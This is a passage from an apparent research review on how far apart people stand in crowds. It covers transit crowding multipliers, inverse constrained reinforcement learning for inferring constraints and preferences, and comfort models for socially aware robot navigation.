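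If g equals 1, people are at that distance as often as they would be by chance. A value below 1 means they avoid that distance, and a value above 1 means they are at it more often than chance. For example, if 2% of real pairs but 4% of shuffled pairs are half a metre apart, g is 0.5.

This comparison removes much of the building's influence. On the platform in Utrecht, shuffled passengers would bunch up beside the escalator just as real ones did, so bunching there would not count as evidence that passengers like company. But the comparison does not remove the influence of tasks, such as trying to hear a friend at a loud party.

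Karamouzas and colleagues applied the method to two very different collections of recordings.

| | Outdoor | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Shopping street and two university sites | Laboratory corridor with a narrow section |
| Recorded trajectories | 1,146 | 354 |
| People per square metre | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| Average walking speed | 0.86 m/s | 0.55 m/s |
| Furthest ahead that people reacted to a collision | 2.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

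*Time to collision* explained how people avoided each other much better than distance alone did. It is the time until two people would bump into each other if both kept their current speed and direction. Two people four metres apart who walk straight at each other at 1.3 metres per second each would collide in about a second and a half. Two people walking side by side at the same speed would never collide, even if they were half a metre apart. Outdoors, people approaching each other quickly kept well apart, while people walking the same way were often close.

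At a given time to collision, g was the same however fast people approached each other. The researchers calculated the strength of avoidance from the logarithm of 1/g and found that it was proportional to 1/(time to collision)², so halving the time made avoidance four times as strong. The same law held in both collections, although crowd density was about nine times as high in one as in the other.

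People in the bottleneck reacted later to impending collisions, which could look like greater tolerance. Karamouzas and colleagues attribute the delay to the people in between, since in a dense crowd someone nearer is usually in the way.

The law describes how people avoid bumping into each other, which is different from how much room they like. Pairs who were not on a collision course showed no sign of avoiding each other beyond about 40 centimetres, less than half of what many people choose in stop-distance tests. The bottleneck data provide little evidence about longer distances, because the crowd was too dense for everyone to keep more than 68 centimetres from their nearest neighbour. Outdoors, people had room to keep two metres apart, but many were walking in small groups, about 60 centimetres apart, which may have hidden some avoidance between strangers. People may also accept being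 closer to somebody for the second it takes to pass them than they would like to be for a whole train journey.

### Intrusion and avoidance numbers

The time-to-collision law does not work for people who are waiting. Cordes and colleagues examined an experiment in which between 27 and 600 people stood inside barriers for about a minute. Hardly anyone was about to collide, and distance described the arrangement of the crowd much better than time to collision did. People were rarely closer than 30 to 40 centimetres, and g had a peak at the distance between nearest neighbours. That peak doesn't show that people prefer that distance, because particles in a liquid produce similar peaks just by being packed together.

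To sort crowds into types, Cordes and colleagues calculate two numbers for each person and average them over the crowd. The *intrusion number* measures how far others have come into a person's space, and the *avoidance number* measures how soon the person will collide with somebody:

- Intrusion by one neighbour = (0.6 ÷ (distance in metres − 0.2))²
- Avoidance = 3 ÷ time to the next collision in seconds

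A person's intrusion number is a sum over all neighbours within 2.4 metres. A neighbour 80 centimetres away adds 1, and one half a metre away adds 4. The waiting crowd averaged 16, equivalent to four neighbours at half a metre. Avoidance counts only the most urgent collision, and a person one second from that collision scores 3.

The two numbers, intrusion and avoidance, help identify which recordings are worth using. When both are low, people have the most freedom to choose their distances. When intrusion is high and avoidance is low, people are packed together but not in each other's way. Crossing streams can have about the same intrusion as a one-way stream, but their avoidance is higher because people have to dodge each other. The types are not always distinct, though. *Classifying Pedestrian Crossing Flows* found large overlaps when it used these numbers to distinguish streams crossing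 at different angles.

Intrusion can also be high when density is very low, as when two people are alone in a large hall and one stands right next to the other. But it can't be used to measure anyone's comfort distance, because the formula assumes one, a social radius of 80 centimetres for everyone. Cordes and colleagues acknowledge that intrusion does not fully reflect how congested people feel.

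### What people give up to avoid a crowd

Spending extra time to avoid a crowd is stronger evidence of disliking it than standing in one place rather than another. Yap and colleagues describe a 1988 study at Seven Sisters, a London Underground station where a third of the rush-hour trains started their journey empty and the rest arrived with passengers already on board. Observers on the platform noted whether people let a crowded train go and waited for an empty one.

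Researchers can use such choices to calculate a *crowding multiplier*, the number of minutes on an uncrowded train that feel as long as one minute on a crowded one. At Seven Sisters it was 2.32 with four standing passengers per square metre, so ten minutes in that crowd felt like 23.

Yap and colleagues used 20,970 real rush-hour journeys from June 2022, when London had no distancing rules. They kept only journeys that people made sometimes by Underground and sometimes by bus, and left out cases where one route was better in every way, so the options people chose between are unusually clear. Each additional standing passenger per square metre added 0.42 to the multiplier. The published statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 0.05 to 0.79, so we can be fairly sure that people disliked crowding but much less sure how strongly.

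In Singapore, some commuters rode away from the city to the end of the line, stayed on the train while it turned round and so got a seat. In *Valuation of sitting and standing in metro trains using revealed preferences*, Tirachini, Sun and colleagues (2016) used a week of smart-card records to estimate how much commuters disliked standing. Yap and colleagues compare their own result with this one and several others, extending some of them to the same density.

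| City | Choice that researchers studied | Multiplier at four standing passengers per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, before the pandemic | Route | 1.65 |
| Singapore, 2011 | Riding backwards for a seat | 1.73 |
| Washington, DC, before the pandemic | Route | 1.84 |
| London, 1988 | Letting a crowded train pass | 2.32 |
| London, 2022 | Underground or bus | 2.69 |

Multipliers can also be converted into money. At the 2022 London rate, a 20-minute journey with two standing passengers per square metre would feel about 17 minutes longer. Fujishima and Matsumoto (2026), in *Estimating Rail Commuter Preferences under Endogenous Crowding*, cite a Dutch study in which rail commuters valued travel time at 15.5 euros an hour. At that value, avoiding the crowd would be worth a little over four euros. This figure is only illustrative, since Londoners may value their time differently.

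All of these multipliers are above 1, so people will give up time to avoid crowded trains. But a crowded train is unpleasant for several reasons. The commuters in Singapore who rode backwards got to sit down, but not necessarily farther from other people, since they ended up one seat's width from a stranger. In Krakow, seats seemed to matter much less. On average, people would wait 8.9 minutes to avoid an overcrowded vehicle if the next one was moderately crowded, and only 9.3 minutes if it had free seats.

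Passengers may also fear that they won't get on. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why do they travel backwards?*, studied the same detour in Beijing, where commuters use it partly because the trains towards the city are often too full to board. The commuters disliked the detour itself. A minute on the train going the wrong way felt like 1.24 minutes on the train going the right way, and a minute waiting at the station where they turned back felt like 1.97 minutes waiting on their usual platform.

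*Taking the path less travelled* (Yap and Cats, 2021) found that in Washington, a minute of ordinary waiting felt like 1.62 minutes on an uncrowded vehicle, but a minute of waiting after failing to board felt like 2.72. Ticket records make it hard to tell a passenger who let a train go from one who couldn't get on, because both arrive later. An observer on the platform, as at Seven Sisters, can see which happened.

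Work schedules limit these choices too. In Krakow, people who had to be somewhere on time would wait about 6 minutes for a moderately crowded vehicle rather than board an overcrowded one, while others would wait 12. Fujishima and Matsumoto used work start times to account for schedules in their study of 2,740 commuters on a Tokyo line. They estimate that crowding makes a minute on a train at its official capacity, which includes standing room, feel only 0.04 minutes longer, and that arriving a minute early is as unwelcome as 0.39 minutes of travel.

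On these figures, half an hour at twice the official capacity is as bad for a commuter as 2.4 extra minutes of travel, while arriving ten minutes early is as bad as 3.9. A commuter would therefore stay on the packed train even if the one ten minutes earlier were empty. Without data on work start times, this choice could look like complete indifference to crowds. The crowding estimate is uncertain, and it fell to zero in some versions of the model that let commuters' desired arrival times differ.

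Asking people what they would do avoids some of these problems, but they may not do what they say. Tirachini and colleagues describe a Paris study in which fewer passengers waited for the next train than surveys had implied.

These studies don't give a comfort distance in centimetres, because they measure how full a carriage is, not how close one passenger stands to another. They are still a useful check on inverse reinforcement learning. If a program infers from passengers' positions that they like to be close to strangers, but the same passengers spend ten minutes avoiding full trains, the program is probably wrong.

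### The same people in several places

Following the same people from a quiet place to a busy one largely solves the problem of self-selection. If a woman stands 120 centimetres from strangers on a quiet platform and 40 on a busy one, the difference can't be due to her being more sensitive than somebody else. But her comfort distance may also have changed, as it seemed to in Haavisto's virtual crowds, so researchers need to ask her about it in both places.

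Her answers would help separate cases that look the same on camera. If she says a stranger at 40 centimetres is much too close, she is putting up with compressed spacing. If she says the distance is fine, researchers can ask whether she would move away if there were room. A rating scale like the one Welsch and colleagues used would work better than skin conductance for this.

Seating studies already combine watching passengers and asking them to some extent. *Passengers' valuations of train seating layout, position and occupancy* pairs a survey experiment with security-camera footage of where passengers prefer to sit. Surveys also need to ask about both empty and crowded trains, because seat preferences can change with crowding. In *Estimating a seat choice model for Dutch suburban train users*, passengers clearly favoured sitting alone, but they chose window seats on an empty train and aisle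 seats on a very crowded one.

Privacy is a serious obstacle to following people in everyday life. Privacy rules prevented Yap and colleagues from linking journeys made with the same card, even under a pseudonym. The Singapore records included an anonymous number for each card, which could in principle link a quiet Sunday journey to one in Monday's rush hour. But those records show only when somebody entered and left a station, not where that person stood. Cameras can record positions, but following one person from day to day would require identifying them, which many people would reasonably refuse.

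Volunteers can agree to be followed, though people who hate crowds may be the least likely to sign up. A fairly simple experiment would have them wait in an enclosure, first with one stranger and later in a full group. The researchers would ask how the distances felt, then open one side of the enclosure without comment and film what happened. People who had been short of room should drift apart, and people who liked being close should mostly stay put. Some would also stay because they were being polite or couldn't be bothered to move, so the researchers would have to ask them again afterwards.

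## Can an algorithm infer constraints and preferences together?

Most recordings of crowds come without interviews or experiments, such as removing a wall to see whether people move apart. A researcher who has only people's positions might still hope that a program can infer both which places were open to them and which they liked.

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* attempts to infer constraints and preferences together. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This method infers which states or actions were forbidden, either using a known reward function or inferring one too. It adds a constraint when doing so makes the observed behaviour more likely.

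The problem also arises in research on how people choose routes and activities. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of this research, points out that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of transport. Two methods can predict the same behaviour equally well even if one attributes it to a preference and the other to a constraint.

### Noticing that an option was missing

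In the earlier example, a person could stand 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres from a stranger, and the true weight on distance was 2 per metre. With all three spots open, 67% of people should take the furthest one. Suppose ten people arrive and none takes it. If the spot were open, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 50,000. Closing the spot in the model makes each of the ten choices about three times as likely, so a program given the weight can infer that something was blocking the spot.

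A rule against using the nearest spot is much harder to detect. Even without a rule, only 9% of people would stand there, so there is a 39% chance that ten people in a row would all stand elsewhere.

Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this reasoning into a method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the reward is known and look for the constraint that rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything people did. The program adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would barely improve the fit. If it could forbid any combination of actions, the best fit would always be to forbid everything nobody did.

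Researchers tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. They first inferred the reward by applying inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The program found the obstacle, but it also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden.

For spacing, a similar approach would learn a reward from passengers on a quiet platform and then infer constraints from passengers at rush hour. This works only if the two groups have similar preferences and being in a crowd doesn't change how much room people want.

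The method also requires that nobody in the data breaks the constraint. Even the few passengers who broke the 1.5-metre rule in Utrecht would stop the program from learning that rule, although it might learn a looser one.

Spacing poses a more basic problem, because the weight people give to distance is what we want to find out. A program can sometimes infer this weight and the constraint together. If none of 100 people take the furthest spot and most take the middle one, a closed spot explains this far better than a liking for closeness. If they only liked closeness, about 21 of them would still take the furthest spot.

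But suppose that only the nearest spot is open, as on a packed train, so everyone stands half a metre from the stranger. Either the other spots were closed, or people like closeness so much that they would never stand anywhere else. Both explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, so the program has no grounds for choosing between them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the number of constraints, meant to keep a program from inferring that too much is forbidden. Here, the penalty would favour the false preference for closeness, because that explanation needs no constraints.

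### Multi-Objective Constraint Inference

People also differ in what they like. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, propose a method for data from several kinds of people who face the same constraints. Nobody tells the program who belongs to which group. It repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how likely each recorded path is to come from each group, given the current weights and constraints.
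2. Fit a separate set of weights for each group with maximum-entropy IRL, counting each path in proportion to how likely it is to belong there.
3. Consider the places that nobody in any group visited. Forbid the one that most improves the fit to all the paths, and continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

Shah and colleagues tested this on a simulated 6-by-6 grid. Half of the simulated people liked to walk on grass and half on rocks, and none could enter water. The program received ten paths from each group, shuffled together. It correctly inferred that one group liked grass and the other liked rocks, and marked the water as forbidden.

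It also marked several ordinary cells as forbidden, including one near the top right corner, because they were not on anyone's route. The program mistook a lack of interest in those cells for a constraint, which is the reverse of the usual error in IRL.

If the threshold is too low, the program forbids cells that people merely disliked, and if it is too high, the program misses real walls. In the three-spot example with somebody on the furthest spot, the program would first fit a weight of −0.83, which wrongly implies that people like closeness. Closing the furthest spot would then improve the average log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 0.23 per person. With a threshold of 0.05, the program would close the spot and then estimate the weight correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would leave the spot open and keep the false preference. Shah and colleagues found the fewest false constraints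 with a threshold of 2, the highest they tried, so the threshold that best avoids false constraints could be a bad one for measuring comfort.

Dividing people into groups helped only slightly. In 50 runs, the program found 95.5% of the forbidden cells with two groups and 93.5% with one. With two groups, its errors about which cells were forbidden were much smaller than those of two earlier methods, including the one in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but they were nearly as small with one group. The improvement over the earlier methods therefore seems to come mostly from something other than the groups.

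Dividing people into groups also suits real crowds poorly. The researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance, but comfort distances vary widely, with no obvious place to divide people. And because the program keeps only constraints that everyone shares, it will treat a constraint on some people as a preference. Passengers who avoid the stairs because they have heavy suitcases would look like a group that dislikes stairs.

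### A gap that nobody enters

People might leave a gap on a platform empty for at least three reasons, and each gives a different prediction of when they would use it.

| Reason | Example | When people would use the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | A pillar fills it | Never |
| Disliked | A stranger is sitting right beside it | When the stranger leaves, or nothing better is free |
| Useless | No train door opens near it | When a longer train is due |

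At the station tables in Leiden, nobody took the stool next to a stranger. A program that looks for constraints would test whether the stool was forbidden. If it classified the stool as forbidden, it would attribute people's avoidance to a rule and lose the clearest sign in the data that they dislike sitting so close. A robot relying on this result would still avoid that stool, but it might not keep its distance from strangers elsewhere.

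These methods often wrongly treat whatever nobody did as forbidden. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) recommend using data from people with different goals in the same place. If passengers go to the far end of the platform whenever a long train is due, the program can infer that nothing blocks that end, which it could not learn from more recordings of passengers waiting for a short train.

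However, varied goals rarely identify a constraint exactly. Kim and colleagues give conditions that would guarantee exact identification, including that the data contain as many distinct kinds of behaviour as there are combinations of place and action. Even Shah's grid, with 36 cells and five actions, would need 180 kinds. Kim and colleagues therefore aim for a constraint that works well on tasks similar to those in the data, which is easier to find. That may be enough to keep a robot from breaking plates, one of their examples, but modelling comfort also requires knowing why people stayed away.

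### Constraints depend on how people move

Even with plenty of data, the program may learn a larger constraint than the one people were trying to respect. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, explain this with a car driving through a forest. A good driver never hits a tree and never heads for one too fast to stop or turn away. The recordings contain neither situation, so the program forbids both.

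The *backward reachable tube* is the set of all states in which failure has happened or is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the program learns this whole set rather than just the location of the trees. The set depends on how the car moves, because a car with weaker brakes needs more distance to stop before hitting a tree.

They checked this with two simulated vehicles that steered around a round obstacle. One could adjust its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. From about 200 pairs of starting points and goals, the program learned a larger forbidden area for the less agile vehicle, although the obstacle was the same size. An agile vehicle that used the less agile one's constraint would be too cautious.

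A similar problem arises with pedestrians. Suppose someone walks at 1.3 metres per second straight towards a stranger, with no room to step aside. If the walker needs half a second to react and another half metre to stop, a collision is unavoidable once they are within about 1.15 metres of the stranger. A program might learn that walking towards people at this speed is forbidden within 1.15 metres, even if the walker would happily stand much closer. This is close to the comfort distance for a conversation, so the two could easily be confused.

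Older adults leave more room than young adults even when passing between two posts, so a program could learn a larger forbidden area from them because of their balance. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several demonstrators who move differently, then keeping only what all the constraints have in common, but they have not tested this. The shared constraint should leave out some of the extra room that slow or unsteady people need, but still include the stopping distance that even the most agile person needs.

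### When the obstacles are other people

Shah's program attaches constraints to fixed cells, which would fail in a crowd because people move. Somebody may occupy a patch of platform at 8:01 and leave it at 8:02. Over an hour, people will have stood on nearly every patch, so the program will have almost no unvisited patches to consider as constraints. It might find the pillars, but it would miss the crowd, and any effect of the crowd would still end up in the preference weights.

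A better approach is to define the constraint relative to other people, such as a minimum distance between two bodies. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) do this for groups of robots in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*. They assume that no robot could improve its path with a small change while the others kept to theirs, and search for constraints that make this true. In a simulation with three drones, their method recovered how much room each one had to leave, which an earlier method that treated the neighbours only as moving obstacles failed to do.

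The calculation is fast enough for a crowd, taking about six seconds for 100 simulated robots with a circular zone around each. The assumptions are harder to satisfy, because the main version works only if we know what each robot is trying to achieve, apart from the constraint. Commuters have many aims, and some of them, including comfort, are unknown.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a loose limit hidden behind a tighter one can't be recovered. If everybody obeys a 1.5-metre rule, their paths will be the same whether they refuse to come within 50 centimetres of a stranger or within 120, so no algorithm can tell the two apart from recordings of those paths.

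Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, infer a constraint from how it changes a robot's actions. Each robot changes its intended action only as much as it needs to stay safe. An observer who knows the intended action and the obstacle's shape and size can work out where the obstacle is from the direction and size of the change. If the obstacle is too far away to affect the robot, the observer cannot locate it this way.

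The robots carry furniture together, so a robot may also swerve to stay the right distance from its partner. The program first checks whether keeping this distance is enough to explain the movement. When both reasons apply, the equations no longer have a unique solution, and the program searches for one close to its initial guess. Friends who walk side by side through a crowd present much the same problem.

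Nobody knows a pedestrian's intended action. Researchers could estimate it from how the same person walks when the way is clear, but people don't always make the smallest change that avoids a collision. Someone who takes a wide detour around a couple having an argument could easily have passed closer.

The newest method has a similar weakness. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate alternatives near each recorded path that would have earned more reward, and treat them as evidence of what was forbidden, since otherwise the demonstrator should have chosen them. This avoids collecting examples of dangerous behaviour, but the main version again assumes a known reward. If that reward includes speed but not manners, the method will treat the quickest path between two people who are talking as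 impossible, when it is only rude.

Some robot builders may not need to know why people stand where they do. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) judge each step of a path by its expected reward and by how closely it resembles the demonstrations, without trying to recover the constraints. They criticise methods that can reject a whole path because of one unfamiliar step. A robot trained their way could return to familiar situations, but if the demonstrations came from full trains, these would include standing right up against strangers.

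A method for real crowds would need data on where everybody was at each moment, which way they were facing and where they were going. It would also have to allow for limits that people sometimes break, which Shah's method can't do. The amount of data needed could also be a problem, since existing methods may need many demonstrations to learn a constraint accurately, according to *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025).

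## How can a comfort model account for density and room shape?

Even if a researcher has worked out which passengers chose their distance from strangers and which were short of room, a robot builder still has to turn this into a comfort model that works in full and empty places and in rooms of different shapes. Giving the model the crowd density and the positions of the walls helps only if it is also trained on data about comfort.

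### Observed spacing and comfort distance

Observed spacing is how far apart people stand at a given density. Observed spacing and comfort distance can both change as a place fills up, but not necessarily by the same amount. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| People per square metre | Observed distance to nearest stranger (invented) | Comfort distance (invented) | Shortfall |
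|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.90 m | 1.10 m | None |
| 1 | 0.75 m | 1.00 m | 0.25 m |
| 2 | 0.58 m | 0.95 m | 0.37 m |
| 4 | 0.45 m | 0.90 m | 0.45 m |

As density rises, comfort distance falls slightly here, as it seemed to in Haavisto's virtual crowds. Observed spacing falls much faster because each person has less floor space. At four people per square metre, people can't all be more than 54 centimetres from their nearest neighbour.

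Adding density as an input helps a model trained on recorded positions predict where people stand, but it still learns the spacing they keep rather than the spacing they find comfortable. At four people per square metre it would predict 45 centimetres, which matches the observed distance, although people would like twice as much. If discomfort rises as steeply as it did in Welsch's experiment, that 45-centimetre shortfall would add about 61 points of discomfort on a scale that ends at 100. In the quiet place the model overestimates instead, predicting 1.90 metres when people would be happy with 1.10.

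*EvoPlan* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated robot whose comfort distance from pedestrians we know, because programmers set it at 1.2 metres. The robot kept that distance at a density of about one person per 120 square metres. Above roughly one person per 60 square metres, no route stayed 1.2 metres from everyone, so its closest approach dropped into Hall's intimate zone. Anyone estimating its comfort distance from its positions would conclude that the distance shrank in crowds, although the setting never changed.

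To learn comfort distance, a model needs ratings, interventions (such as pressing a button to stop an approaching robot) or choices that people made with room to spare. Even ratings can mislead if the instructions tell raters how crowding should affect their scores. In *SocNav1* (Manso, Núñez and colleagues, 2019), 12 people scored drawings of a robot in a room with people, according to how much the robot disturbed those people. The guidelines said that closer distances are acceptable in small rooms with many people and that, in general, a higher density should mean a higher score. *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) describes a follow-up dataset whose instructions repeat the point about small, full rooms. A model trained on either set of scores may well learn that people tolerate closeness better in a crowd, but the raters may only have been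 following the instructions.

### Fixed zones and adjustable zones

The simplest design gives everybody the same zone everywhere. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, each person's zone is the sum of four bell-shaped curves, one for each of Hall's zones. With the published settings, the penalty for being near one person is about 0.42 at 45 centimetres, 0.22 at one metre and 0.06 at two metres. The program adds the penalties from everyone within five metres and maps the total to a range from 0 to 1.

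Density matters in this design only because each additional person adds a penalty. The zones stay the same size, which assumes that comfort distance doesn't shrink in a crowd. If it does shrink, the robot will keep more distance than people need. Walls don't affect the zones either.

Other designers let the zone change shape. Melo and Moreno (2022), in *Socially Reactive Navigation Models for Mobile Robots*, use a cost that can be written like this:

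- Cost = A × exp(−f² ÷ (2σ²) − s² ÷ (2σₛ²))

The terms are:

- A is the cost at the spot where the person is standing.
- f is how far the robot is in front of the person or behind them, and s is how far it is to the side.
- σ is the length of the zone. It has one value in front of the person and a smaller one behind, because people tend to mind more about what is in front of them.
- σₛ is the width of the zone to each side.
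- exp makes the cost fall smoothly from A towards zero as the robot moves away.

Melo and Moreno start with widths of 120 centimetres in front of the person, 100 to each side and about 92 behind. With these widths, the estimated discomfort from a robot one metre to the person's side is 0.61 × A. If the program halves the sideways width to 50 centimetres, the estimate at the same spot drops to 0.14 × A. The estimate therefore depends on how the program chooses the widths.

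The program sizes each person's zone mostly according to the space available. It checks for obstacles in four directions from the person. If the gap between the zone and a wall is too narrow for the robot, the program shrinks the zone on that side until the robot can pass, but never to less than the size of a body. RoboComp's *Adaptive Personal Space* describes a similar method, which subtracts the robot's diameter and a safety margin from the distance between the person and the wall.

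This keeps the robot from getting stuck, but it oddly implies that people want less room from a bigger robot. If the wall is 1.5 metres from the person, a robot that needs 60 centimetres to get past leaves the person a zone of 90 centimetres, while a robot that needs 90 centimetres leaves a zone of only 60.

Melo and Moreno's rule for conversations has a similar problem. When two members of a group face each other, the program sets the length of each person's zone to half the distance between them, so it treats observed spacing as comfort distance. This is reasonable for friends who chose where to stand, but if the program classified two strangers squeezed face to face on a train as a conversation, it would give them tiny zones. Melo and Moreno tested this part of the method by measuring how much space it left for a robot to join a group, not by asking people how they felt.

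A narrow corridor might also call for a larger zone. *A flexible and adaptive spatial density model* starts from the idea that personal space differs between a narrow corridor and a wide room. That may be true. The men in Worchel's study kept more distance in a small rectangular room than in a large one, but Haavisto found no effect of room size.

It seems better to treat whether the robot fits and whether people are comfortable as separate questions. The planner can use the walls to determine whether the robot fits, while the comfort penalty stays at whatever level people's ratings support. A tight pass then remains possible but carries a high penalty, which the robot can compare with waiting for a few seconds. If the program shrinks the comfort zone instead, the planner will treat a tight pass as harmless.

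### Learning the effect of walls and neighbours

A designer can let a program learn from ratings how much walls and neighbours matter, instead of writing rules for the widths. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) did this with a neural network in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*. They turned real and simulated paths of a robot crossing a room into animated views from above, and people scored each one with a slider. After dropping inconsistent raters, they had 4,402 scored paths from 22 people. The network's inputs include the distance to the nearest person, object and wall, and the number of people within 40, 60 and 80 centimetres of the robot.

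The researchers also made versions of many scenes with some or all of the walls removed and the path unchanged. This is a good way to isolate the effect of walls, because the robot's distance from people is the same in every version.

On paths the network had not seen, its scores correlated with the raters' scores at 0.80. The robot's minimum distance from people correlated with the raters' scores at only 0.01, but this rose to 0.40 when the researchers compared rankings instead of raw values. This is probably because an extra half-metre matters when the robot is close but hardly matters when it is four metres away, and a straight line can't capture that pattern.

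People rated the whole path, including whether the robot reached its goal, so these scores measure more than comfort. The network also counts neighbours around the robot rather than around the person the robot is passing. It therefore doesn't distinguish somebody hemmed in on three sides from somebody standing alone, as long as the robot is a metre away from everyone.

Room shape can also be an input to inverse reinforcement learning, as in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a simulated robot learned to give way to a person coming through a narrow crossing. Recorded paths are a sensible source for learning this kind of courtesy, but not for learning comfort distance.

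### Updating risk estimates on the move

A robot can also revise its estimates as it goes. Sun, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation*, trained three neural networks on 39,653 simulated situations. While the robot is moving, it repeats three steps:

1. It picks several points where it could go next, and each network estimates how risky each point is.
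2. It discards points on which the networks disagree strongly, since this suggests a situation unlike the training data. It also discards points where the risk could plausibly be too high.
3. It heads for the remaining point with the lowest estimated risk.

The three networks stay fixed while their estimates change from moment to moment. They learned from a hand-written formula rather than from people's comfort ratings. The formula adds up closeness to obstacles, how directly the robot is heading towards someone, and how far it is from its goal. If the formula is wrong about crowds, all three networks will learn the same mistake, so checking for disagreement between them won't catch it. The check would be more useful in a model trained on comfort ratings, where disagreement could indicate that the robot had entered an unfamiliar kind of building.

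### How comfortable are people when a robot passes?

In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers aged 23 to 41 walk towards a real robot and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. Each volunteer walked alone, five times, in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. The robot drove at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking speed, for half of the volunteers and at 2.8 for the other half. They believed it was driving itself, but an operator was steering it by remote control. Of the 160 trials, 158 produced usable data.

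Comfort averaged 4.04 with the slower robot and 3.56 with the faster one. To compare the possible influences, the researchers used *distance correlation*, a statistic that detects curved as well as straight-line relationships. It ranges from 0 for unrelated quantities to 1, although in a small sample even unrelated quantities usually score somewhat above 0.

| What the researchers measured | Distance correlation with comfort | Could it be chance? |
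|---|---|---|
| Shortest projected time to collision | 0.269 | Unlikely |
| Minimum distance | 0.219 | Unlikely |
| Robot speed | 0.214 | Unlikely |
| Sideways distance when passing | 0.167 | Yes |
| Sharpest curve in the robot's path | 0.107 | Yes |

Projected time to collision is how long the robot would take to reach the person if the gap kept closing at its current rate. It was slightly more closely related to comfort than distance or speed was, but all these relationships are weak. People were comfortable (a rating of 4 or 5) in 47 of 62 trials (76%) when the robot stayed at least a metre away, and in 48 of 83 (58%) when it came closer.

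Distance may matter more than these figures suggest, because the pedestrians could also move. Someone who is nervous about robots may step well aside and still give a low rating, while someone who is relaxed may let a robot pass close by and rate it highly. Both would weaken the measured link between distance and comfort.

Ratings rose sharply with distance up to about half a metre and then levelled off, so Jafari and colleagues suggest that robots stay more than 0.5 metres away. This is a sensible minimum for a robot passing one person in a fairly wide hallway, but the ratings provide little evidence about crowds or about how close a robot should stand to somebody for ten minutes.

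Jafari and colleagues also combined six measurements into a single predictor. People were comfortable in 78% of the trials it classified as comfortable and in 49% of the rest. But they chose its cut-offs from the same trials, and they acknowledge that a proper test needs separate data.

### Other hallway experiments

People disliked very close passes in earlier hallway experiments, but the results differ on how much distance is enough. According to Jafari and colleagues, Pacchierotti and colleagues tested sideways gaps of 20, 30 and 40 centimetres in 2006, and people were most comfortable with 40, the largest. They may have wanted even more, like the people in Leiden who took the furthest stool. Neggers and colleagues found that comfort kept rising with sideways distance and that people wanted more room from faster robots. In Jafari's hallway, comfort seemed to peak at 75 to 100 centimetres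 and then fall, but few passes were wider than that and the pattern could be due to chance.

A robot can also use a hallway's length. *Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot that changes lanes early, while the person is still well outside the range of personal space. Forty-two people judged how safe, smooth and polite it was. At blind corners, none of the robot's ways of moving did significantly better than the others, and people's preferences varied widely. A blind corner hides the robot until it is close, which removes the chance to react early. A model that uses only the distance to the nearest wall would not account for this.

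How a robot moves also affects comfort. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) found that pedestrians were more comfortable with remote-controlled robots than with two kinds of self-driving ones, probably because the remote-controlled robots moved more smoothly. *Can I join you?* (2026) compared ways for humanoid robots to reposition themselves in a lift, a crowded room and a hallway. People rated the proposed method favourably even though another method intruded on personal space less often. A comfort model that uses only distance will therefore misattribute discomfort from jerky driving to distance.

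### When do people stop an approaching robot?

In *CALM*, a paper written for a 2027 conference, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk slowly towards each of 41 seated participants from 3.5 metres away. Participants pressed a mouse button to stop the robot at the closest distance they still found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, with its hands between 0 and 45 centimetres in front of its body. Everyone did the test in two rooms, one 2.5 by 5 metres and the other 5 by 5 metres.

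| Reach of the arms | Average stopping distance, narrow room | Average stopping distance, wide room | Distance that suits 80% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm (arms down) | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| 45 cm (straight out) | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

The researchers measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. People stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres further away when its arms were straight out than when they were down. But the outstretched hands reached 45 centimetres further forward, so the gap between the person and the nearest part of the robot shrank by about 10 centimetres. People may have judged the distance from both the robot's body and its hands. Either way, they wanted more room when the robot took up more, the opposite of what the zone-shrinking rule implies.

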